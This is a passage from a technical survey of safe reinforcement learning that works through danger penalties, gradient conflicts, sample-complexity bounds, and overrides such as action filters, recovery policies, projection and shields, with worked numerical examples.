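Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the penalty itself can rule out. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward per step, with every reward between 0 and 1, and let $D(\pi)$ be the average danger score of the states it visits. Without a penalty the best policy is $\pi^*$. With the penalty it is $\tilde\pi$, the policy that maximises $J(\pi)-\lambda D(\pi)$. Suppose that $\pi^*$ is in the danger zone at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, and that the fear model gives scores of at most 1 inside the zone and 0 outside it. Then

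$$J(\pi^*)\;\ge\;J(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-\lambda\varepsilon$$

The left inequality holds because no policy earns more than $\pi^*$. For the right one, $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ once both pay the penalty:

$$J(\tilde\pi)-\lambda D(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-\lambda D(\pi^*)$$

Rearranging gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;\lambda\big[D(\pi^*)-D(\tilde\pi)\big]\;\le\;\lambda\varepsilon$$

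since $D(\pi^*)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ and $D(\tilde\pi)$ is at least zero.

Lipton and colleagues used $\lambda=0.5$ in their Atari games. If the best policy spends 1 percent of its time in danger, this penalty can reduce reward by at most 0.005 per step on this reward scale. With the $\lambda=40$ they used in their hill task, the limit is 0.4. If the best policy spends 2.5 percent of its time in danger, that limit rises to 1 and no longer excludes any possible loss. The actual loss can still be small, because standing just outside the danger zone on the hill reduces reward by only about 5 percent.

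The middle expression in the last formula is more informative than $\lambda\varepsilon$ because it shows that the agent never gives up more than $\lambda$ units of reward per unit of danger removed. At the fork with $\lambda=3$, moving from the short route to the long one lowers the chance of a fall by 0.18, so the agent could give up at most 0.54 units of reward, and it actually gives up 0.30.

The proof needs an accurate fear model only to show that $D(\pi^*)\le\varepsilon$. If false alarms raise the average score along the path of $\pi^*$ to 0.1, the limit at $\lambda=0.5$ rises from 0.005 to 0.05, even though the policy is hardly ever in danger.

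### What errors in the fear model add

The second theorem of Lipton and colleagues compares an agent that has a learned fear model with one that has a perfect model. A comparison like the one above shows where the difference comes from. Let $\hat D$ be the average score from the learned model, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises $J-\lambda\hat D$. If the perfect model sets the penalties, $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\tilde\pi$ by at most

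$$\lambda\underbrace{\big[\hat D(\tilde\pi)-D(\tilde\pi)\big]}_{\text{false alarms on the ideal path}}+\;\lambda\underbrace{\big[D(\hat\pi)-\hat D(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{missed danger on the learned path}}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, false alarms of 0.04 and missed danger of 0.02 reduce the task reward by at most 0.03. Raising $\lambda$ to 40 raises that limit to 2.4, which is more than the whole range of the task reward.

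Lipton and colleagues bound these errors by the classifier's error rate. At the normal discount factor $\gamma$, this gives the limit described earlier, of the order of $X=\lambda\,(VC+\log(1/p))/N$ for $N$ labelled examples. The theorem also covers an agent that plans with a smaller discount factor, $\gamma_p$. Leaving out constants, the bound is then

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_p}\,X+\frac{\gamma-\gamma_p}{1-\gamma_p}$$

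A shorter horizon leaves fewer steps over which errors can add up, but it also gives less weight to later reward. The two fractions sum to 1, so the bound is a weighted average of $X$ and 1. Shortening the horizon therefore lowers the bound only if $X$ is greater than 1, and then the bound is above 1 at every horizon, which is too high to be useful. Whenever the bound is useful, the normal discount factor is the best choice.

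An appendix adds a term because the fear model learns from states that the previous policy visited. The term is proportional to $\lambda$ and to how much the visited states change from one update to the next. A large penalty weight is therefore riskiest early in training, when the policy changes fastest.

### When reward and danger gradients oppose each other

One reason the penalty may slow learning is that the reward and danger parts of the update partly cancel. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a gradient conflict as a positive inner product between the reward gradient $g_r$ and the cost gradient $g_c$. A small step along $g_r$ then raises both reward and cost.

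The penalised gradient is $g_r-\lambda g_c$. If $g_r$ and $\lambda g_c$ both have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$, the combined gradient has length $2\sin(\theta/2)$:

| Angle between reward and cost gradients | Length of the combined gradient |
|---|---|
| 90° | 1.41 |
| 60° | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.52 |
| 10° | 0.17 |

The fork is the extreme case because the reward and penalty gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A penalty weight of 1.5 leaves only a tenth of the original gradient. Optimisers that rescale small gradients can restore the step size, but they amplify the noise by the same factor.

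Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a remedy called PCRPO. When the gradient that raises reward and the gradient that lowers cost are more than 90 degrees apart, PCRPO removes from each the part that opposes the other and averages the results. They argue that this always gives a step at least as long as averaging the original gradients would.

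Projection lengthens the average of two conflicting gradients if they have equal length. At 150 degrees, two gradients of length 1 have an average of length 0.26, and projection lengthens it to 0.48. But the direction stays the same, so a higher learning rate would have the same effect. If the danger gradient is ten times as long as the reward gradient, the projected step is shorter than the plain average, at 2.7 against 4.6. Projection is still useful here because the projected step improves both reward and safety, whereas the plain average would lower reward. The benefit comes from the direction of the step, so its length is a poor explanation for faster learning.

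In the PCRPO paper's experiments, the method converged faster than PPO-Lagrangian and two other constrained methods. On a task where a simulated humanoid stands up, it also earned more reward, with lower safety cost, than a variant that projects only one gradient. These tests don't show how much the conflict between gradients slowed the other methods, because those methods also differ from PCRPO in how they enforce the limit.

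Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, measured how often conflicts occur. Their method, COX-Q, checks each exploratory action whose estimated cost is over the limit and records a conflict if the combined direction would lower the predicted reward or raise the predicted cost. Conflicts occurred in fewer than 10 percent of the first 200,000 steps in simulated navigation tasks, and in fewer than 2 percent in a pushing task. Li and colleagues attribute the low rates to widely spaced obstacles.

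Conflict is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of slow learning in those tasks, but the measurement probably understates it. The critics underestimated cost early in training, so some unsafe actions were classified as safe and could not be counted as conflicts. The measurement was also made one action at a time, while an update to the actor's parameters combines many states. The reward and danger gradients for that update can oppose each other even if conflicts are rare for individual actions.

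*SB-TRPO* reports the angles between whole policy updates and the reward gradient. With a cost limit of zero, most updates from CPO and C-TRPO, another constrained version of TRPO, were at about 90 degrees or more to the gradient. Such updates leave reward unchanged or reduce it, and the paper concludes that both methods spend much of their time restoring safety.

Loosening the strict limit to 15 made the constrained agents less safe in the easier tasks without much improving their reward, and in the harder tasks reward rose modestly. If the strict limit had been the only obstacle, reward should have risen considerably. Opposed updates may have slowed these agents, but something else also held back their reward.

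### Less exploration near danger

A danger penalty also changes which experience the agent collects. Suppose a valuable reward lies five steps out on a narrow ledge, and the agent has a 0.5 chance of continuing at each step. It reaches the reward in about one attempt in 32. If the penalty lowers that chance to 0.2, it reaches the reward in about one in 3,125. The agent may settle on another policy long before it learns the value of crossing the ledge.

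*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* gives a theoretical account of slower learning under strict limits. After $T$ updates with learning rate $\eta$, the gap between the agent's return and the best return is at most

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T}+K\,\frac{\sum_t\lambda_t}{\eta T},\qquad K\le(1-d)+\frac{4\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $d$ is the danger budget and $\delta$ limits how far each update can move the policy. A stricter budget raises $K$, which the paper takes to mean slower convergence.

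At the realistic settings $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limit on $K$ is about 5,600, and tightening the budget from 0.1 to 0 raises it by only 0.1, so the budget's direct effect on $K$ can't explain why agents with stricter budgets learned visibly more slowly in the experiments. The penalty weights $\lambda_t$ matter much more. The paper assumes they fall throughout training, which keeps their sum bounded. But a multiplier rises whenever the agent exceeds its budget, and if it settles at a positive value, the last term never shrinks to zero.

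Li and colleagues come closer to isolating exploration. In the SMARTS driving simulator, they compared COX-Q with TQC-ORAC, an agent that has the same kind of critics and a different rule for exploration. COX-Q adjusts its exploratory actions to avoid conflicts between reward and danger. The cost limit was 0.01, so low that the car counted as unsafe throughout training and conflicts were frequent. After 512,000 training steps, each agent drove 2,000 test episodes:

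| Scenario | Agent | Collisions in tests | Timeouts in tests | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | TQC-ORAC | 97 | 887 | 3,215 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | TQC-ORAC | 18 | 12 | 3,589 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 12 | 0 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | TQC-ORAC | 28 | 86 | 3,837 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 21 | 5 | 1,794 |

When overtaking, the two agents crashed about equally often, but TQC-ORAC timed out in 44 percent of episodes, meaning that the car hadn't reached its goal after 60 seconds. This suggests that poorly directed exploration can leave an agent overcautious even though it has more accidents while learning. But Li and colleagues trained each agent only once, so the 887 timeouts could come from one unlucky run.

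A designer can also permit more risk when the agent's current danger is low. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, limit the danger advantage of each action according to the danger of the current state. In the simplest version of their rule, with a tolerance of 0.2, an agent at a danger of 0.05 may take an action that raises it by up to 0.15, while an agent at 0.3 must lower it by at least 0.1. They report 23.8 percent more reward than earlier safe methods, with almost no violations during training. Their agent also corrects unsafe actions before taking them, so the freedom to explore may account for only part of the gain.

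### Early errors and noisy gradients

A new danger critic makes large errors, and they do the most damage when they differ between actions. At the fork, suppose the critic correctly gives the short route a danger of 0.20 but gives the long one 0.40 instead of 0.02. With $\lambda=3$, the penalty then triples the short route's lead from 0.30 to 0.90, pushing the policy harder towards the more dangerous route.

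The walking robot in *Learning to be Safe* earned more reward when its danger critic kept training. The researchers attributed this to the correction of excessive pessimism. That fits this explanation, but a direct test would compare two agents that are identical except that one has exact danger scores.

Critics can also underestimate cost early in training. This happened in the navigation tasks of Li and colleagues, and the agents exceeded their limits. Li and colleagues consider this underestimation the main bottleneck when costs are sparse. One cause is that the actor is trained to choose actions with low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low by mistake. If four actions all have a true cost of 10 and the critic's errors are 2, 1, −1 and −2, the penalty favours the action whose estimated cost is 8. The critic then uses that estimate to calculate the targets for earlier states,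 so the error spreads to them.

*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an extreme case with SAC-Lagrangian. The total cost in the task could only be between 0 and 100, but the cost critic's output had no lower limit. Its estimate fell to about −800, and the agent's return collapsed. Keeping the critic's predictions at or above zero prevents this.

Even an unbiased danger critic adds noise. If the errors in the two advantages are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$, the error in the penalised advantage has variance

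$$\sigma_r^2+\lambda^2\sigma_c^2$$

With $\sigma_r=1$, $\sigma_c=0.5$ and $\lambda=3$, the variance is 3.25 times that of the reward alone, so the agent needs 3.25 times as much data for an equally precise estimate. When Di Castro and colleagues replaced their risk critic with single noisy samples, the reward dropped, and this drop isolates part of the effect.

For actors that learn from the slope of the critics, noise in that slope matters most. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) notes that early in training the combined slope of the reward and cost critics tends to be noisy and irregular and may point towards many poor actions, so the agent may need to learn slowly to stay stable. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, SAC-Lagrangian used an actor learning rate of 0.000005 on tasks where a robot has to reach goals.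 Raising it sixtyfold to 0.0003, the value that worked on speed-limit tasks, reduced the return on one of the goal tasks to about zero. This shows how fragile training can be, but the goal tasks might require a slow actor even without a penalty.

### How much data a danger limit requires

An agent also has to collect enough data to learn what is dangerous. It needs about 1,500 independent attempts to estimate a 1 percent chance of catastrophe to within half a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. It needs about 15,000 to estimate a 0.1 percent chance with the same relative precision.

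Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculate how much data the constrained problem requires in the worst case. They consider a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and a simulator that can show the outcome of any action in any state. The agent's final policy must come within $e$ of the best permitted return. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of simulated steps it needs is:

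| Requirement on the final policy | Simulated steps |
|---|---|
| No cost limit | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3e^2}$ |
| Cost may exceed the limit by up to $e$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3e^2}$ |
| Cost may not exceed the limit | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2e^2}$ |

The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the difference between the cost limit and the cost of the safest possible policy. If small violations are acceptable, the cost limit doesn't increase the amount of data the agent needs. If they aren't, the agent needs $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$ times as much. With $\gamma=0.99$, total rewards and costs can be as high as 100, and the factor is 100 for a Slater constant of 10 and 10,000 for a Slater constant of 1. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

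The extra factor comes from the safety margin. An agent that must not exceed the limit has to aim for a stricter one, because its estimates contain errors. Tightening the limit by $\Delta$ can reduce return by up to $\Delta/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$, because the correct multiplier can be as large as the range of returns, $1/(1-\gamma)$, divided by $\zeta$. To keep that loss below $e$, the agent can use a margin of at most $e(1-\gamma)\zeta$. It then has to estimate cost to within $\Delta$ instead of $e$, and the amount of data it needs grows as $1/\Delta^2$.

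*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the same approach for average reward per step, the measure in the $\lambda\varepsilon$ bound. It tightens the limit by $e\zeta/32$, and the amount of data it needs grows as $1/(e^2\zeta^2)$ again.

A simulator that can start from any state lets the agent study catastrophes without going through the steps that lead to them. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) find the same contrast for an agent that has to learn from its own episodes. If small violations are acceptable, the number of episodes their algorithm needs matches the known minimum for a problem with no cost limit. If no violations are allowed, it needs $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\zeta$ is the cost limit minus the safest policy's cost. With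 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, the factor is 1,600 if the safest policy has zero cost and 10,000 if its cost is 15.

These results suggest that a cost limit with some tolerance doesn't have to slow learning much, so the slow learning in many experiments probably comes from the algorithms. But the results apply to problems with a finite number of states, not to neural networks, and they don't cover how many catastrophes happen during training. The tolerance also has to be small relative to the danger. If the limit is one catastrophe in 1,000 episodes, a tolerance of 0.01 would permit 11. Reducing the tolerance to 0.0005 requires 400 times as much data.

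### When the penalty speeds up learning

A danger penalty can speed up learning when the task's reward gives the agent little to learn from. In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken scores only by getting across a busy road. Lipton and colleagues found that an agent with a fear model improved rapidly, while an ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes. Collisions happen long before the first successful crossing, so the fear model gave the agent a signal before it had earned any reward. If some optimal policy never enters the danger zone, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the penalty does not lower the agent's final reward.

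The penalty alone can't teach the chicken to cross, because the chicken can avoid every car by staying on the pavement. The penalty helps only if the agent keeps exploring and the warnings differ between good and bad moments to cross. Lipton and colleagues compared the fear model only with ordinary DQNs in this game, so a simple negative reward for each collision might have worked as well.

The penalty can also help by keeping episodes from ending early. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it survives 100 steps in only 0.6 percent of episodes. Reducing the risk to 1 percent raises this to 37 percent, so an agent whose goal is 100 steps away would have about 60 times as many chances to reach it. This may be why the agents in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* earned as much reward as unconstrained ones, since a failure ended the episode in those tasks.

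### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer can use danger warnings to guide learning without changing which policy is best. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function $\Phi$ of the state to each reward:

$$r'_t=r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

If the potential is $\Phi(s)=-\lambda d(s)$, where $d(s)$ is the danger score, the extra reward is $\lambda\,[d(s_t)-\gamma d(s_{t+1})]$. The agent loses reward when it moves into danger and gains reward when it moves out.

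To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every term cancels except the first and the last. If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, or if the episode never ends and $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)=\lambda d(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

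For example, let $\lambda=10$ and $\gamma=1$, and suppose an agent walks to a cliff edge through states with danger scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, then falls. The extra reward is −5 for each of the two steps towards the edge and +10 for the fall, because the potential returns to zero when the episode ends. The total is zero. If the designer leaves the potential at −10 after the fall, the total is −10, which is an ordinary penalty for catastrophes and can change the best policy.

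The proof assumes that $d$ stays fixed. If the danger critic changes during an episode, the terms cancel only if each state has the same score when the agent enters and leaves it.

Shaping affects how quickly the agent learns by changing the reward critic's starting point. The extra rewards in an A2C segment cancel except at its two ends, so a shaped reward critic that starts at zero gives the same advantages as an ordinary one that starts at $-\lambda d(s)$. Learning therefore begins as if dangerous states were worth less, and later experience can correct this. Once the critic is accurate, shaping no longer changes any action's advantage.

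Shaping therefore avoids the permanent loss of reward in the $\lambda\varepsilon$ bound, but it can't make the best policy safer. At the fork, the agent may try the long route sooner, but if it learns to maximise return, it will still end up taking the short route and falling on one trip in five. The fear model's penalty has no matching bonus for leaving danger, so it can change the best policy.

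## Penalising the actor compared with overriding it

A penalty changes what the actor learns, so it can conflict with the task reward in every update. An algorithm can instead use the same danger estimate to control which actions the agent carries out, by rejecting the actor's dangerous proposals, switching to another policy when danger is high, or replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

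Overriding the actor in this way avoids the gradient conflict described earlier, but the safety limit itself still reduces reward. At the fork, an agent barred from the short route earns 0.7 on the long one, whether a penalty or an override keeps it there.

### Rejecting dangerous actions

The method in *Learning to be Safe*, called SQRL, filters the policy with a threshold $\epsilon$ on the danger score:

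$$\bar\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi(a|s) & \text{if } Q_c(s,a)\le\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With continuous actions the agent can't score every possibility, so it works from a sample:

1. The actor proposes several actions.
2. The danger critic scores each one.
3. The agent discards those above the threshold and draws one of the rest, favouring actions that the actor makes more probable.
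4. If every action is above the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest score.

In the experiments, this last resort usually steadied the robot but left it little chance to earn more reward in that episode.

The paper tests the threshold on a task much like the fork, where the agent can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them. With a threshold of 0.05 the agent takes the longer route, and with 0.2 it crosses the bridge. The designer can therefore set a level of danger without converting it into units of reward.

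An agent can stay below the threshold at every step and still be likely to fail during the episode. With the default threshold of 0.1 and danger discount factor of 0.7, an agent with a 4.7 percent chance of failing at every step has a danger score just under 0.1. The filter lets it continue, although it would fail in 99 percent of 100-step episodes. The paper proves that the discounted probability of failure stays below the threshold, but the proof assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above $\epsilon$, which rules out small repeated risks like this one. The proof also assumes an exact danger critic and a way to stay safe from every safe state.

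The filter has another weakness, which is that the actor learns almost nothing about the actions it blocks. Suppose each action has its own logit in a softmax policy, and the filter blocks action $b$. For every other action, the derivative of $\log\pi(a|s)$ with respect to the logit of $b$ is $-\pi(b|s)$. The expected A2C gradient on that logit is then

$$-\pi(b|s)\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big]=0$$

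because advantages average to zero under the policy that actually acts. At the fork, an actor that starts at even odds would still propose the short route half the time after any amount of training. Without the filter, it would fall on 11 percent of its trips.

SQRL deals with this by adding a penalty to the actor's objective when the agent moves to a new task. The penalty is the danger score times a multiplier, and it encourages the actor to propose actions that pass the filter. The published results therefore measure the combined effect of the filter and the penalty.

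In the lava task, SQRL was the only method that stayed safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1 percent. With SQRL, the simulated walking robot fell about 5 percent of the time, roughly a third as often as with plain SAC. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily there, since SAC lost reward whenever unsafe exploration ended an episode early. In a task where a robot hand rotates a cube, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but plain SAC earned more reward. The paper describes SQRL's policy in that task as overly cautious, so false alarms can still reduce reward when the critic filters actions.

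### Handing control to a recovery policy

Recovery RL, the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, trains two policies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores danger, while the recovery policy chooses actions that minimise the danger score. At each step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The danger critic scores it.
3. If the score is at or below the threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses a different one.
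4. The algorithm stores the executed action and its cost as training data for the danger critic and the recovery policy.
5. For the task policy, the algorithm stores the *proposed* action with the reward and next state that followed, even if the recovery policy acted.

The relabelling in step 5 lets the task policy learn what its proposals lead to. Suppose it proposes the short route at the fork and the recovery policy takes the long one. The stored data then give the short route a return of 0.7, so proposing it no longer looks better than proposing the long one. Without relabelling, the reward critic gets no data on that proposal and may keep overrating it. In a task of lifting a block with a gripper, agents without relabelling rarely succeeded.

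The task policy in effect learns in a modified environment, where proposing a dangerous action leads to a recovery action. This environment keeps changing as the danger critic and recovery policy learn. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue informally that improvement in the modified environment carries over to the real task, but they assume that the modified environment stays fixed after pretraining.

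The recovery policy has two versions. The model-free version trains a network to lower the critic's danger score, as an ordinary actor is trained to raise reward. The model-based version learns to predict the next states and searches for a short sequence of actions with the lowest total danger.

The recovery policy may have little time to act. In one maze, the discount factor for danger is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.15. A crash that is certain to happen in three steps has a score of 0.125, which is below the threshold, so the recovery policy takes over only when the crash is at most two steps away.

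### Recovery RL against penalties and multipliers

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. Three are navigation tasks in which the agent knows its position, and the fourth is a maze that the agent sees only through camera images. In the other two, a gripper must lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, and one of these adds a second arm that moves through the workspace. A violation ends the episode in every task.

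All the agents used SAC to learn the task, and each simulated result averages ten runs. The methods differed in how they used danger and in whether they started with recorded examples of violations:

| Method | Use of danger | Offline violation data |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | No |
| Reward penalty | Subtracts a fixed amount from the reward at each violation | No |
| Lagrangian relaxation | Penalises the danger score in the actor's loss and learns the weight | Yes |
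| RSPO | Same penalty, with a weight that falls steadily to zero | Yes |
| RCPO | Subtracts the weighted danger score from every reward and learns the weight | Yes |
| SQRL | Lagrangian relaxation plus the action filter | Yes |
| Recovery RL | Switches to the recovery policy | Yes |

The researchers collected the offline data by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle, or by adding noise to the gripper's movements near the blocks. Each simulated task had 8,000 to 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 to 3,466 contained violations. The results count only violations during later training. This omission is reasonable if the violations in the offline data happened under supervision, but it leaves out part of the harm of learning.

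The main measure is

$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1}$$

with both counts accumulated over training. The researchers tuned every method to maximise it. By their account, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method across the simulated tasks.

When violations are rare, each one changes this ratio sharply. An agent with 200 successes scores 201 with no violations, 100.5 with one and about 20 with nine, so a difference of nine violations can produce a tenfold advantage. The separate counts of successes and violations are clearer. The earlier methods often succeeded about as many times as Recovery RL but with many more violations. Recovery RL matched or exceeded the success rate of the next best method in every task except the one with the moving arm.

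The researchers also tested Recovery RL on a physical surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only overhead camera images. Recovery RL was about three times better on the same ratio, but the test had three runs per method and compared it only with the unconstrained and Lagrangian agents.

Thananjeyan and colleagues say they included the plain reward penalty because of its "surprising efficacy and simplicity". It used neither the danger critic nor the offline data, so comparing it with Recovery RL can't separate the benefit of overriding the actor from the benefit of the data. The data mattered, because Recovery RL performed much worse on the block task without pretraining. Pretraining on 1,000 recorded steps was enough for good performance.

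The comparison with the four methods that shared the critic and the data is fairer, except in the case of RCPO. The version of RCPO used here subtracts the long-run danger score from every reward, and the repeated counting described earlier may have put it at a disadvantage.

A designer can also guess a sensible setting for a new task more easily with overriding, because a threshold on a probability doesn't depend on the units of the reward. The best fixed penalty ranged from 20 in the image maze to 3,000 in one of the navigation tasks, while Recovery RL's thresholds all lay between 0.05 and 0.35.

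Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was active when violations occurred. In the simpler block task, it was active for at least 95 percent of violations. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation, perhaps because the warning came too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy wasn't active for any of the violations. The critic had missed the danger each time, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

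### Projecting an unsafe action onto a safe one

Projection keeps as much of the actor's proposal as possible. If the actor proposes $u$, the agent carries out the closest safe action:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{\tilde u}\;\tfrac12\lVert\tilde u-u\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to $\tilde u$ being safe in state } s$$

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) define the safe actions with mathematical constraints instead of a learned danger critic. For example, they calculate a set of states in which a pendulum can remain safe despite disturbances, and allow only actions that keep it there. This guarantees safety during and after training, provided the model of the system is correct. A designer could project onto the actions with low danger scores instead, but errors in the critic would remove the guarantee. The method also assumes that the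 safe actions form a convex set, so that there is exactly one closest safe action, but the actions to which a neural network gives low danger scores may not form such a set.

Projection can leave the actor without a useful gradient. Suppose steering angles up to 0.3 are safe. Proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 both become 0.3, so they lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If an A2C actor proposes angles around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, almost every proposal becomes 0.3, so these proposals have the same expected return and their advantages average zero. The agent may never discover that an angle of 0.1 would earn more.

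A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the projection changes an action:

$$h=w\,\lVert u-u_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$$

With $w=1$, the penalty is 0.36 for a proposed action of 0.9 and 0.04 for one of 0.5, so reducing the penalty moves the actor's proposals towards the safe range. The penalty measures how far the projection had to move the action, not the probability of harm, which is zero if the projection works.

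Markgraf and colleagues also introduce a separate penalty critic, which predicts the discounted total of these corrections. It learns from the target

$$y_t=w\,\lVert u_t-u_{\text{safe},t}\rVert^2+\gamma\,q_{\text{pen}}(s_{t+1},u_{t+1})$$

and its gradient is subtracted from the actor's task gradient. This is the same design as a danger critic, with the size of the correction as the cost. Because it looks ahead, it can discourage an action that is safe now but leads to large corrections later. A simpler penalty on the current correction alone can pull the actor only as far as the edge of the safe set.

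The researchers tested four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, controlling a building's energy use, and steering a point past obstacles to a goal. They trained each agent seven times with $w$ at 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and compared the best setting of each method. For A2C, the penalty critic is equivalent to subtracting the penalty from the reward. It improved return substantially on the pendulum and quadrotor and slightly on energy management. It lowered return slightly on the navigation task, even at the best weight.

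The difference is consistent with how closely safety and reward align in each task. The pendulum and quadrotor earn the most reward near the balance point, which is also well inside the safe set, so the penalty pushes the actor towards high-reward actions. In the navigation task, the shortest path passes close to the obstacles, so a penalty for touching the edge of the safe set works against the task.

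The agreement between safety and the task also affects the best penalty weight, but doesn't determine it. On the navigation task, the penalty critic learned most reliably with a low weight. On the quadrotor, it needed a higher weight before it learned steadily and interventions fell, while on the pendulum both happened at every weight tested. When the penalty was subtracted from the reward instead, large weights could greatly reduce the pendulum's return, even though safety and the task agree there too.

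The separate penalty critic is more useful for TD3, an actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single action and learns from the critic's gradient. In TD3, the designer can pass this gradient through the projection, but the projection removes the part that points towards the safe set's interior. The penalty critic restores a gradient in that direction. Passing the gradient through the projection, with either the penalty critic or the simpler penalty on the current correction, matched or beat TD3 with a reward penalty, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

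### Fixed penalties compared with a shield

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, compared penalties with a gentler kind of override. Their agent drives through a grid of streets and chooses options, each of which takes it to the next intersection in one direction. A safety critic estimates the probability that the agent will complete option $o$ safely, and a shield reweights the policy accordingly:

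$$\pi_{\text{shield}}(o|s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}|s,o)\,\pi(o|s)}{\sum_{o'}P(\text{safe}|s,o')\,\pi(o'|s)}$$

The shield works well when some options are almost certainly unsafe, but it barely affects moderate risks. At the fork, the short route is safe 80 percent of the time and the long one 98 percent. If the policy initially favours neither route, the shield lowers the probability of taking the short one only from 50 percent to 45 percent.

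The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Pedestrians block the direct route during school hours. On the large map, the agent must also avoid a military zone, which requires a long detour. On the smaller, stochastic map, the agent has a 30 percent chance at each step of repeating its last movement instead of making the one it chose.

Before the main comparison, the researchers tried six fixed penalties for each violation, with five runs per setting:

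| Penalty per violation | Large map: return | Large map: violations | Stochastic map: return | Stochastic map: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.000 | 139.9 | 0.716 | 112.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 144.4 | 0.693 | 110.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.000 | 146.9 | 0.681 | 110.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.000 | 139.4 | 0.704 | 104.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.000 | 146.7 | 0.702 | 94.1 |
| 1.00 | 0.000 | 144.5 | 0.679 | 98.6 |

On the large map, even the smallest penalty stopped the agent from learning the task, although the same agent without a penalty learned it consistently. As in the earlier ledge example, the agent probably learned to avoid the hazards before it found the distant goal. On the stochastic map, raising the fixed penalty from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced return by only 2 percent, but it also reduced violations by only 16 percent.

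Using a learned multiplier also meant choosing between safety and success on the large map. With a cost limit of zero, a small multiplier step size gave a return of 0.607 with 817 violations, while the largest gave a return of zero with 206. Two intermediate settings gave returns of 0.405 and 0.203, almost exactly two thirds and one third of 0.607. Each setting had three runs, so probably two runs learned the task at the first intermediate setting and one at the second, while the others failed completely.

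In the main comparison, with ten runs per method, the shielded agent learned both tasks. On the large map, it had 83 percent fewer violations than the multiplier method when its safety critic learned alongside the policy, and almost no violations when the critic was trained beforehand. On the stochastic map, it had 79 percent fewer violations than the fixed-penalty method when the critic learned alongside the policy, and 99 percent fewer when the critic was trained beforehand.

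However, the shield had much better information. It started with correct safety rules and received noise-free readings of the neighbouring squares, while the penalised agent had to work out the hazards from its coordinates, the school hours and its violations. The fixed penalty also applied only when the agent committed a violation. The experiment therefore shows the limits of a plain penalty, and a penalty based on the same safety critic might have done better.

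### Choosing between a penalty and an override

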